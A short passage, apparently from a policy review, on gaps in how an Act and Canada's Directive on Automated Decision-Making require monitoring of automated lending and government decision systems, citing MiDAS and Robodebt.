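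Solozobov points out that the Act does not specify how a lender should monitor a model whose outcomes are late or missing. A supplier might therefore meet its duty by studying only approved borrowers, and never learn about wrong refusals. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered the fixed rules behind MiDAS or the arithmetic behind Robodebt.

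Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers rule-based systems. Shen and colleagues quote its requirement that federal agencies monitor the outcomes of automated decisions "on a scheduled basis" to guard against unintended results. Agencies must also publish information on how effective their systems are. Shen and colleagues caution that such monitoring depends on someone specifying what counts as abnormal, and may miss consequences that nobody thought to measure.
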